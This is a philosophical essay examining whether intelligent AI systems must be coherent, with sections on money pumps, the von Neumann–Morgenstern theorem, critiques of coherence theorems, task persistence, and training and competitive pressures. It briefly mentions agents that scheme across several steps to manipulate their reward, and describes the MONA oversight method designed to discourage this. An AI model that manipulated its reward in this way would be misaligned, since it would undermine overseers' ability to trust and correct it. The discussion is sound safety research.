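Sometimes it is unclear what a mind believes. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), an essay on how minds come to have effects on the world, describes someone holding an object that looks symmetrical but is heavier on one side. The person's grip allows for the uneven weight. Later, going by the object's appearance, they push it too far over the edge of a table, and it falls. It would be misleading to say either that the person knew about the uneven weight or that they did not.

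Coherent beliefs do not guarantee coherent preferences. Neta imagines Vacillating Vanya, who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla until he orders chocolate, and then prefers vanilla. If he changes his order to vanilla, he prefers chocolate again. Vanya could predict all this perfectly and have no inconsistent beliefs.

### Preference coherence and the money pump

Preferences are coherent if they satisfy certain consistency conditions, of which transitivity is the best known: whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. Suppose an agent violates it by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent owns A, and would pay a dollar for a swap to something it prefers. A trader then makes three offers:

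1. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays a dollar and swaps A for C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it pays a dollar and swaps C for B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it pays a dollar and swaps B for A.

The agent now owns A again and has three dollars less. The trader can repeat this until the money runs out, which is why philosophers call the arrangement a money pump.

Each swap looks reasonable on its own, because the agent gets something it prefers at a price it thinks worth paying. The pump needs a trader who makes the right offers, and an agent that foresaw all three might refuse the first. But foresight would not make its preferences consistent. If it had to take one of the three items, it would prefer another to whichever it took.

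Vanya's preferences are transitive at any one moment, but a trader could still use him as a money pump by charging him for each change of flavour. Whether someone's preferences are coherent may therefore depend on whether one considers them at a single moment or over a period of time.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows if preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms. The axioms concern gambles, which give each of several outcomes a definite chance. In words, and in the order in which Demski, an AI safety researcher, lists them, they are:

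- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes both with the same chance of a third thing. A person who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

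According to the theorem, any agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For example, someone might like a week at the sea best, a week in the hills next and a week at home least. We can give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the sea and home is exactly as good to this person as a guaranteed week in the hills. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of the sea, the hills have a utility of 0.6. A gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of home has an expected utility of 0.7, so the person will prefer it to the hills. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale.

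The theorem shows only that an agent satisfying the axioms chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, though people often read more into it. The agent need not calculate expected utilities or represent them internally. The theorem also does not restrict what the agent wants, so somebody who cared only about counting grains of sand could satisfy every axiom. The theorem assumes the axioms, so it does not show that any real creature satisfies them or ought to. The money pump is one argument that real creatures ought to satisfy them, but whether intelligent agents will come to do so is a separate question.

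The theorem does not test an agent's beliefs either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances, like those of a fair roulette wheel. An agent could therefore satisfy all four axioms and still have contradictory beliefs about Roman history. Other versions of expected utility theory use the agent's own degrees of belief, which links consistent beliefs to consistent preferences.

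Of the axioms, completeness seems least like a demand for consistency. A student with no view on whether it would be better to be a good violinist or a good surgeon doesn't seem to contradict herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity or any other genuine requirement. By that standard, an agent can be coherent without a utility function that settles every choice.

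### One fixed goal

Single-goal coherence is behaviour that is well described as the pursuit of one fixed goal. A chess program has it, since one can predict a lot about its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. The description has to be a good one, because any behaviour can be badly described as the pursuit of one fixed goal. The AI safety researcher johnswentworth (2024) points out in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that any system, even a rock lying still, maximises some utility function over whole histories, namely the one that gives a high score to whatever the system actually does and a low score to everything else.

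He therefore looks at goals about how things end up at some later time, because not every pattern of behaviour can fit such a goal. Suppose a system with one move left always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If it cares only about what it ends up with, it must value a carrot above a cookie, a pizza above a carrot, and a cookie above a pizza, which would make the cookie worth more than itself. The only way to avoid this contradiction is for the system to value all three equally. With enough cycles like this, it would have to value everything equally and so would have no goal.

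This is a useful test, but a system can fail it without being aimless. A commenter on the post gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt and to always act with honour and integrity. Bob's second aim is about how he acts rather than the outcome, so he may turn down the quickest way out of debt.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum post, reserves the term "strong coherence" for systems such as expected utility maximisers, and holds that no human or other animal is one. This is plausible for most people, who care about many unrelated things. Such a person may still have orderly preferences. A father who gardens and plays in a band might always skip a concert for his daughter's birthday, and skip the gardening for a concert. One could write down a utility function for him with a term for each thing he cares about, but calling this list of goals a single goal would not help anyone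 predict what he will do. A person can also have one goal and incoherent preferences. A runner who lives only to win marathons might prefer the first of three pairs of shoes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

### Parts that work together, and tasks that take years

Internal coordination is the degree to which the parts or successive actions of a system support rather than undo one another. Someone who pushes and pulls a door handle at the same time has little of it, while carrying a heavy box requires more, because both hands must lift together or the box will tip. It doesn't require a mind, since the parts of an engine can be very well coordinated. Neta mentions the parts of a complex machine as an example of coherence that has nothing to do with rationality.

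A system with a single goal may still be badly coordinated. For example, a charity that exists only to relieve hunger might have two offices that keep outbidding each other for the same grain. Every employee works toward that goal, but each office makes the other's work more expensive.

Coordination may also be brief. *Cohering and decohering* (2023), a blog essay, describes someone scrolling aimlessly through Twitter who smells burning and sees that dinner is on fire. For a few minutes, everything they do, from turning off the gas to running for the extinguisher, is aimed at putting out the fire. Afterward they may well go back to scrolling aimlessly.

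Long-task persistence is the ability to keep many actions directed at one task over a long stretch. The 2022 essay's example is a construction crew that digs trenches, pours concrete, puts up a frame and finally adds a roof. For most of that time nobody can live in the building, and the early work is useful only if somebody does the later work. A thermostat may run for thirty years, but it lacks long-task persistence because it responds only to the present temperature and does nothing to prepare for later.

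The crew could be excellent at this and still have incoherent preferences as a group. Suppose three builders vote on the colour of the front door. The first ranks red above green above blue, the second green above blue above red, and the third blue above red above green. Majorities prefer red to green, green to blue, and blue to red. Each builder's preferences are transitive but the crew's are not, so a paint salesman could keep charging the crew to switch to a colour it prefers. The crew can still build the house. Persistence doesn't require consistent beliefs either. An inventor may work on a perpetual-motion machine for thirty years and fill notebooks with theories that contradict each other.

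### Is coherence more than the absence of conflict?

Most philosophers who write about coherent attitudes assume that attitudes cohere whenever they don't clash. Fogal and Risberg (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, reject this assumption. Suppose you intend to go for a run and believe that you must get out of bed to do so. If you also intend to get out of bed, your attitudes fit together, and if you intend to stay in bed, they clash. Suppose instead that you intend to go for a run, believe that you need pasta for dinner, and intend to call your mother. These attitudes neither fit together nor clash, because they have nothing to do with each other.

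On Fogal and Risberg's account, attitudes are coherent when some support others and incoherent when some oppose others. Attitudes can also do neither, so coherence and incoherence are opposites in the way pleasure and pain are, unlike visibility and invisibility, one of which every physical object must have. Coherent attitudes need not be sensible or kind. If a man intends to hurt himself, believes he can do it only by hurting somebody else, and so intends to hurt somebody else, his attitudes are coherent.

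The philosopher Alex Worsnip suggested in reply that there may be a weaker notion of coherence, which requires only that nothing clashes. Fogal and Risberg answer that this would still leave the stronger notion unexplained. They add that opposites of this kind usually have similar explanations, as tallness and shortness both concern height, so a theory that cannot explain strong coherence is probably wrong about incoherence too. That last step is open to doubt, since what holds for most opposites may not hold for these. The threefold distinction is much harder to deny. (Their "strong coherence" is mutual support among attitudes and does not require a single goal.)

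A machine with thousands of unrelated aims, none of which conflict, is coherent in the weak sense but not in the strong one, because no aim supports any other. Someone who claims that intelligence requires coherence may mean only that the parts of an intelligent mind cannot conflict, or may be making the much stronger claim that they must be connected.

Neta asks whether one can explain coherence without mentioning rationality. Several philosophers have tried to do so with formulas that measure how well a set of propositions fits together. Tomoji Shogenji's formula divides the probability that all the propositions are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two tosses of a fair coin, the propositions "the first toss lands heads" and "the second toss lands heads" have a 1/4 probability of both being true, and the product of their separate probabilities is also 1/4, so the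 score is 1. If the second proposition is instead "both tosses land heads", the probability that both propositions are true is still 1/4, but the product is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the score is 2. The two sets contain the same information, yet the formula gives the second twice the score. Neta cites a proof by Moretti and Akiba that the other formal measures proposed by 2007 have the same fault.

Another difficulty arises in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner. You can coherently be 99.9 per cent confident that any given ticket will lose, but you cannot coherently believe outright that each will lose and that one will win. The propositions are the same in both cases, so a formula that depends only on the propositions will not distinguish them.

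Neta concludes that coherence is obeying all the rules of rationality that forbid combinations of attitudes, such as believing something and its opposite. A rule does not count if it forbids a combination only because one of the attitudes is irrational on its own. The test for such a rule is whether a person who broke it would need luck to escape ruin, as the victim of a Dutch book does.

On this account, "rational thinkers are coherent" is true but uninformative, since coherence is by definition one part of rationality. This does not show that intelligent machines are coherent, because few of the usual definitions of intelligence mention rationality, and Neta's account covers only beliefs, plans, stories and other representations, not how a machine works. The account also seems open to Fogal and Risberg's objection, because a random collection of attitudes can obey every rule that forbids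 a combination of attitudes.

Incoherence isn't always due to a lack of ability. Another of Neta's characters, Dreaming Dante, spends half his life in dreams as vivid and orderly as his waking experiences. In the dreams he is always some non-human creature, and he can never tell whether he is awake. His experiences as a whole do not cohere, and being more intelligent might not change that.

### Counting down from an ideal and up from a rock

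The 2022 essay draws a distinction that cuts across all these senses. *Counting-down* coherence is the absence of waste, compared with a perfectly efficient agent. Waste includes preferences that a trader can exploit, inconsistent beliefs, a $20 bill left on the pavement, and work done one day and undone the next. *Counting-up* coherence is what a mind's elements accomplish together, compared with a rock, which does nothing. A farmer who rotates crops, adjusts the irrigation, breaks up the soil and spreads fertiliser has a good deal of it, because all these actions help increase the harvest.

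How much waste one finds depends on the ideal one chooses. According to *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, evolution is very efficient at spreading any single mutation that would greatly help an animal to reproduce. By that standard, it wastes little. It looks more wasteful when compared with an engineer who could redesign the whole animal. One of the giraffe's nerves runs down the neck and back up to the larynx, and the engineer would route it directly.

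The essay argues that enough counting-up coherence eventually starts to look like counting-down coherence. As a mind becomes better at combining its abilities, it makes fewer errors, and an observer finds it harder to point out any waste. The essay expects this trend to continue because the methods that brought the mind that far will probably keep working.

In 2026 a commenter on RobertM's post gave reasons to doubt this, at least for creatures like us. The commenter proposed the term "relative coherence" for how well a system organises its parts, compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and uses them quite well to get fed when hungry and to sleep when tired. The commenter, an adult, does vastly more but suspects that they also waste far more value.

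In an invented example, an infant has five abilities, which form 10 pairs, and an adult has a hundred, which form 4,950. If the infant makes good use of 8 pairs and the adult of 1,980, the adult has higher absolute coherence but lower relative coherence, because it uses only 40 per cent of its pairs and the infant uses 80 per cent. Each new ability can be combined with all the old ones, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of abilities. The two kinds of coherence would agree only if the mind's skill at combining its abilities kept pace with the number of pairs.

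Relative coherence resembles counting-down coherence but uses a different standard of comparison. Counting-down coherence compares a system with a perfectly efficient agent, and a rock misses every opportunity such an agent would take. Relative coherence compares the system with what small rearrangements of its own parts could achieve. A rock wastes nothing by this standard, because no small rearrangement would make it useful, even though its absolute coherence is zero.

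### Rocks, thermostats and other test systems

A rock has no beliefs or preferences, so none of them conflict. Either it passes those tests trivially or the tests don't apply, and neither result counts in its favour. A thermostat does better because its behaviour is well described as pursuing one temperature, and its sensor and switch work together. If it has preferences, they concern only temperature and are transitive. But it has no long tasks and hardly anything to combine, so its absolute coherence is very low. People who call a thermostat more coherent than a human are probably thinking of single-goal or relative coherence, while those who find this absurd may be thinking of long-task persistence or absolute coherence.

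The table compares these systems with some of the earlier examples. "Ordinary" means about as good as most people's. The weather program's forecasts never contradict each other.

| System | Consistency of belief | Preference coherence | Single-goal coherence | Internal coordination | Long-task persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Nothing to test | Nothing to test | Trivial only | Nothing to coordinate | None |
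| Thermostat | At most one belief | High, for temperature only | High | High | None |
| Weather program | High | Nothing to test | Doubtful | High | Low |
| Vacillating Vanya | Can be high | High at each moment, low over time | Low | Low | Low |
| Person putting out a fire | Ordinary | Ordinary | High for a few minutes | High for a few minutes | Not tested |
| Charity with rival offices | Ordinary | Ordinary | High | Low | Ordinary |
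| Construction crew | Ordinary | Low for the front door | High during the job | High | High |
| Perpetual-motion inventor | Low | Ordinary | High | Ordinary | High |

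## Arguments that intelligence requires coherence

A thermostat is coherent in several senses but not intelligent, so coherence and intelligence are distinct properties. Coherence could still be part of intelligence, or something that intelligence tends to produce. The four main arguments for such a link in writing on AI are based on the losses that incoherent agents suffer, the demands of long tasks, the meaning of "superintelligence", and the ways in which training, competition and self-improvement remove waste. Such an argument might show that the concept of intelligence includes coherence, or only that something pushes intelligent systems towards coherence, or neither. Which of these it shows depends on what "intelligence" and "coherence" mean in each premise.

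### The argument from exploitability

The best-known argument generalises the money pump. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, bases it on the idea of a dominated strategy, which leaves an agent worse off than some available alternative in at least one respect it cares about, and better off in none. With a step about goals that people often add, the argument runs as follows:

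1. An agent that does not act as if maximising expected utility will follow dominated strategies in some situations. (Coherence here is preference coherence.)
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent does not follow dominated strategies. (Intelligence here is competence, since an agent could be able to avoid waste and still not do so.)
3. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent acts as if maximising expected utility.
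4. An agent that acts as if maximising expected utility is pursuing a goal in the world. (Coherence is now single-goal coherence.)
5. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent is pursuing a goal in the world.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people. If he buys the transplant and not the machine, he could save two more lives by switching, and have $900,000 left for other patients. If he is already saving as many lives as he can, no such switch is possible, and an observer can describe him as paying a consistent price for a life, perhaps $500,000. (Purchases too big for his remaining budget complicate this slightly.) Robert may never have thought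 about such a price, and might find the idea repugnant.

Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices that involve chance. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first with a coin toss added, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

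A person with both preferences might be given a switch set to "$1 million for certain". If a coin lands heads, they get nothing. If it lands tails, they get whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, they would pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin then landed tails, they would prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, leaving them two pennies poorer than if they had never touched it.

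Yudkowsky acknowledges that these are illustrations, not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He answers that people would not notice the remaining waste in a machine much more intelligent than they are, so the machine would look coherent to them. Similarly, a beginner watching a chess grandmaster cannot find the bad moves, though a stronger player might. But this answer supports the weaker conclusion that the machine has no incoherence people can detect.

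### Whether the theorems support the argument

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite and concluded that none of them establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument behind his illustrations, connects dominated strategies with expected utility. However, it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have such preferences.

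This leaves the money pumps, which Thornley thinks fail to justify completeness. Suppose an agent doesn't prefer a Fabergé egg to its wedding album, or the album to the egg. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. An agent that accepted both offers would have paid a dollar for nothing. But its preferences also allow it to follow a rule of never taking anything worse than something it has already turned down. After trading away the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences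 are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book defending money-pump arguments, objected in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* that once the egg is gone, the agent has no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar, since nothing still on offer is better. Thornley replied that he was asking how advanced machines will behave, not what rationality requires. This is a good reply if the aim is prediction. A machine that never loses money in this way might have complete preferences, or it might have gaps in its preferences and a sensible rule for choosing. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they would not apply to a machine with gaps.

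Another commenter complained that Thornley's title is plainly false, because real theorems bear on coherence. Thornley answered that people can use the phrase "coherence theorem" however they like, since the first premise is false whatever they call the theorems. That part of their disagreement was verbal by Chalmers's test.

The axioms of continuity and independence face objections of their own. As Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some bad outcome, the same penny to avoid a 1 per cent risk, and the same again for a 0.1 per cent risk, without end. This may be odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. (Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump works if one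 only wants to model how a machine behaves.)

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop independence too without becoming exploitable. For example, the person with the switch could choose a policy before the toss and keep to it. They would pay the first penny, for the gamble they preferred at the time, but not the second.

A very competent agent would not keep paying to travel in circles. The objections are compatible with this, but they show that an agent can avoid such losses without a utility function that covers everything.

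### Whether maximising utility means having a goal

Even if the theorems proved all that their defenders hope, an intelligent agent would act as if maximising some utility function, which a rock also does. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Both the rock and the robot perfectly maximise a utility function that rewards whatever they do. Nobody can exploit the robot, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

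The argument from exploitability therefore seems to equivocate about what agents can care about. If an agent can care about whole histories, every unexploitable agent maximises a utility function, but so do twitching robots, so we can't predict anything from it. If an agent can care only about how things end up, maximising a utility function restricts its behaviour, but then we need a reason to think that intelligent agents care only about that, and people often care about more. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Grace (2021) notes that an airline hasn't money-pumped a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because the customer may simply have wanted to visit Paris.

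A twitching robot is useless, but some useful machines also maximise a utility function without pursuing a goal by any means available. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading program that gets a utility of 1 for copying a pure profit-maximiser whenever the latter's choice is legal, and for making no trade whenever it is not. This program maximises its utility function but would not make an illegal trade for profit.

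Shah thinks that even the twitching robot could in principle be intelligent. It might predict the world very accurately and know how to change it, but never act on that knowledge. This treats intelligence as capability, in an extreme form that Legg and Hutter would reject because the robot would earn hardly any reward. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but points out that this follows from facts about the people who build machines, not from coherence.

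In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez replied that a utility function is a needlessly long description of a twitching robot, because "it twitches" is much shorter. By contrast, "it tries to win" describes a good chess program far more briefly than a list of its replies to every position would. Comparing the lengths of descriptions is a sensible way to tell which systems have single-goal coherence, but it gives no reason to think that all intelligent systems have it.

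### Incoherence on the inside

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could in principle behave in any way, but she denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to forecasts. Forecasts are about what is likely, rather than everything that is possible, and an agent whose preferences conflict with one another is likely to change its behaviour.

She imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evening. The membership now costs $6 a week and includes classes that the user can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that made this sequence ideal, such as one that rewarded agreeing to things. But if Assistant-Bot just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently across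 comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off later.

Grace expects agents that reform themselves to end up much as they were, but less conflicted. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less, and so get more of what it wants. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is, on average, also pressure towards pursuing goals.

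This assumes that an incoherent creature has reason to reform by its own standards, which Grace questions in a note. Suppose an agent thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It could pay $2 for an apple, sell it for $1, and consider both trades fair. We would say that it lost a dollar, but its own valuations imply that $1 and $2 are equally good. If it holds to them, it has as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. In practice, people in this situation usually have a firmer preference to appeal to, such as a preference for more money over less.

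Some systems may have no preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that such systems might face no pressure towards coherence, since their choices could not frustrate their preferences. Grace therefore makes a good case that agents face causal pressure towards coherence if they have preferences, notice when these conflict, and can change them, but she does not show that an intelligent agent must be coherent.

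### The coherence of caches

johnswentworth gets a firmer result by asking a narrower question. He begins with a program that calculates the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. To save work, the program stores its answers in a list called a cache. Suppose that a fault changes the 8 to an 11. Someone who sees only the entries 3, 5 and 11 can tell that something is wrong, because 3 + 5 is not 11. They don't have to look at the rest of the list. johnswentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries fits the rule that it should. If every group fits, and the first two entries are right, the whole list is right.

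He then considers a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number earns points. On each turn, the player chooses one of four operations:

- add 2
- subtract 1
- double the number if it is a multiple of 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number below 0 or above 99 does nothing. A program can play perfectly if it stores, for each number on each turn, the most points that a player can still get from there. We can call this the number's value, V. From 23, the four operations lead to 25, 22, 23 and 70, so the value of 23 on turn t must satisfy this rule:

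V(23, t) = the largest of V(25, t+1), V(22, t+1), V(23, t+1) and V(70, t+1)

If those four values are 45, 20, 30 and 60, for example, the value of 23 must be 60, and a stored value of 80 would be an error. The same rule holds whichever final numbers earn the most points, because it depends on the game rather than the player's goal. An observer could therefore check whether a player's values were coherent without knowing what the player was trying to achieve.

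Something similar can go wrong in people. We learn to value many things as means to other ends, such as broccoli because somebody told us it was healthy. Someone may also learn to value spreading a slogan, and keep doing so even though it serves nothing they ultimately want.

According to johnswentworth, a system whose stored values break the rule does not maximise any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because a fault that doubled every value for one turn would make the values break the rule without changing the player's choices. His test with the cookie, the carrot and the pizza avoids this problem because it is based on the choices themselves.

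By that test, an agent that cares only about some later outcome and pursues it perfectly must be coherent, because its choices cannot reveal circular preferences among the outcomes it could reach. The assumptions are strict, however: each action has one certain result, only the final state counts, and the agent makes no mistakes. *A simple toy coherence theorem* likewise gives value only to the final state and leaves out chance. johnswentworth expects similar results to hold approximately for nearly perfect agents, but doesn't prove it. Most definitions of intelligence also don't require pursuing one distant outcome. Someone with Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" might care about a different outcome every day.

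### The argument from tasks

Another argument does without theorems about preferences and starts from what it takes to get a long piece of work done:

1. Long and varied tasks take many actions, most of which are useful only if later actions build on them.
2. A process that keeps changing its aim will not direct enough actions at one task to finish it. (Coherence here is long-task persistence, together with some internal coordination.)
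3. A highly intelligent system can finish such tasks. (Intelligence here is competence at long tasks.)
4. Therefore, a highly intelligent system is coherent, at least while it works on such a task.

Researchers in a three-year drug trial have to record the same symptoms in the same way throughout. If they recorded a different symptom every month, nobody could compare the records, however brilliant the researchers were.

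Tasks differ in how much incoherence they allow. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and one in every ten actions undoes an earlier step. Every ten actions then bring a net gain of eight steps, so the task takes about 1,250 actions, which is wasteful but tolerable. If 45 in every hundred actions undo a step, the task takes about 10,000 actions. In other tasks, a single lapse can ruin everything. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance of such a lapse, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Coherence is therefore close to necessary for long tasks of this kind, whereas a lack of it only adds extra actions when mistakes can be repaired.

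This coherence also need not extend beyond the task. A surgeon may concentrate throughout a six-hour operation yet often leave projects unfinished and break promises outside work.

A more serious objection is that the process that does the work may not be a single mind. For example, a land registry can keep good records for a century while its clerks come and go, each seeing a file for an hour and following a written procedure. One clerk may hold contradictory opinions and have goals that change from day to day, but the registry's procedures, files and checks keep its work consistent.

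An AI agent that works on a piece of software for a week is also a process with many parts, including a language model (a system trained to produce text), the user's instructions, notes from earlier in the week, programs that run tests, and perhaps other copies of the model that check the work. The model might pursue conflicting aims under different instructions, and the agent could still carry out each project coherently. Conversely, a process can be incoherent even when the mind within it is coherent, as when a single-minded engineer works for managers who change the design every week.

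Defenders of the argument can reply that, as tasks get longer, the model itself has to supply more of the steadiness. A model that lost track of its work every half hour would need constant supervision, and people use AI agents partly to avoid supervising the work. A model that learned on the job and worked for months without a break would also be more like a single mind than like a registry full of clerks. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how engineers will build AI agents. Even if the prediction is right, a model that sticks to every task it receives may have no aim that lasts from one task to the next.

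The argument does show that one narrow notion, competence at long tasks, includes another, persistence with those tasks. It does not show that any mind within the process has a single goal, or even consistent preferences, since the construction crew finished its house without agreeing on the colour of the door.

### The argument from definition

Some people answer that a machine with muddled aims would not count as a superintelligence in the first place. Their reasoning is roughly this:

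1. A superintelligence is, by definition, far more useful than people in nearly every kind of work. (Intelligence here is competence.)
2. A machine with muddled aims would not be useful in this way. (Coherence here is the ability to keep to an aim without working against it.)
3. Therefore, no machine with muddled aims is a superintelligence.

The argument is valid, and if "nearly every kind of work" includes long tasks, the argument from tasks supports its second premise. The first premise is a stipulation, which anyone may make. But suppose a laboratory builds a machine that answers scientific questions better than anyone alive. When the laboratory asks it to run a research institute for a year, the machine starts forty projects and abandons all of them. By this definition, the machine is not superintelligent, even though it can still design a drug or a poison for anyone who asks.

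Everyone can agree that the machine has a lot of intelligence₂ (the ability to solve problems that someone poses) but little intelligence₁ (reliable success over long periods). The definition does not settle whether such machines are possible, how long they would remain muddled, or whether engineers will build one before building a machine with both kinds of intelligence.

The laboratory's machine would also be very useful, despite its muddled aims. Its owners could ask what it would do if it had a certain goal and certain tools, and then carry out the answer. The people and the machine together would form a coherent process, but the goal would come from the owners, and the machine's own aims could remain as muddled as before. The machine's usefulness therefore does not show, as some people think, that any sufficiently good answering machine will soon become a goal-seeker.

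Shah argues that if "superintelligent" implies having goals, people may not want to build a superintelligence, since they could build other systems that are just as useful without the risks that come with goals. The argument from definition does show that the concept of intelligence includes coherence, but only because its first premise defines intelligence that way.

### The argument from selection and self-modification

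The last argument concerns causes. Whatever the words mean, several forces might make intelligent systems more coherent over time:

1. Incoherence wastes things that an agent, its makers or its customers want. (Coherence here includes both preference coherence and internal coordination.)
2. Agents, makers and competitive markets tend to remove waste that they can find and fix.
3. The more intelligent a system is, the easier it is to find and fix its waste. (Intelligence here is capability, including the capability to examine and improve oneself.)
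4. Therefore, more intelligent systems tend to be more coherent.

Grace describes three ways this could happen. Agents could reform themselves, their makers or a training process could reform them, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. She works out only self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar.

An agent with two conflicting drives has a reason to reform itself. It is like two people who share a car, want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. Both would do better if they agreed on a route, and the agent could similarly settle on a compromise between its drives. It would then act much like an agent with one set of priorities. But it would have to notice the conflict, want to end it and be able to alter itself. Understanding a conflict is not always enough to end it, as people find when they try to break a habit. Self-examination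 also takes time and effort that the agent could have used to learn about the world.

An AI's makers can have reasons to remove its inconsistencies even when the AI itself has no reason to. In one of Grace's examples, an AI values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, which need not conflict with anything else it wants. But if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you have spent $2 more than necessary, so you have a reason to change the AI.

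Training may remove a lot of incoherence without anyone looking for it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions and gets rewards for good results. A program that walks in circles in a maze takes longer to reach the exit, so training discourages it. This also partly answers Shah, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an agent that cares only about performing one exact sequence of twitches.

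However, training removes only the incoherence that lowers the reward. Two conflicting aims can both survive if they never conflict during training. Designers also choose what to reward. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes MONA, a method in which designers reward an agent for its current step and for an overseer's opinion of its actions, but not for what happens later. This discourages the agent from multi-step schemes to manipulate its reward.

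Agents that care about how they act can be harder to train. A trading firm learns its profits every day, but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. The 2026 post suggests a rough upper limit of two training runs instead of one, the first to train an agent to maximise profit and the second to train another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. Exploitability doesn't settle which agents are easier to train, which will be more competitive, or which will stay the same once AI systems do AI research, so the post concludes that people should argue about these questions directly.

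Competition removes some kinds of incoherence much faster than others. Traders would soon take money from a program that priced shares inconsistently, but they would have little chance to exploit its inconsistent taste in music. A commenter on Thornley's essay asked who would ever money-pump a superintelligence, and whether one that learned to avoid exploitation in financial markets would need to apply that lesson to all its preferences. The commenter added that an agent that removes exploitable preferences must give up some of what it wanted, which is also a loss. Competition could therefore produce agents that are very coherent about money but incoherent about much else.

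Grace does not know how strong these forces are. She points out that people still make incoherent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that this is weak evidence about machines, because computers have quickly done things that took humans a very long time, and some human incoherence may be useful, as hypocrisy can be for a social animal.

It is also uncertain whether greater intelligence makes incoherence easier to remove overall. A more capable system may be better at finding its own conflicts, but it also has more abilities and aims that can conflict, like the adult whose hundred abilities form 4,950 pairs. The argument gives good reason to expect some causal pressure towards coherence. Whether that pressure is enough to remove conflicts as fast as new ones arise has to be tested, and the answer may differ between kinds of machine.

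## Cases in which intelligence and coherence come apart

None of these arguments rules out a system that is highly intelligent and, in some sense, incoherent. The test by cases requires clear examples of each property without the other. Psychologists and economists have also gathered a good deal of evidence about people by measuring how consistently they reason and choose, and comparing this with their intelligence.

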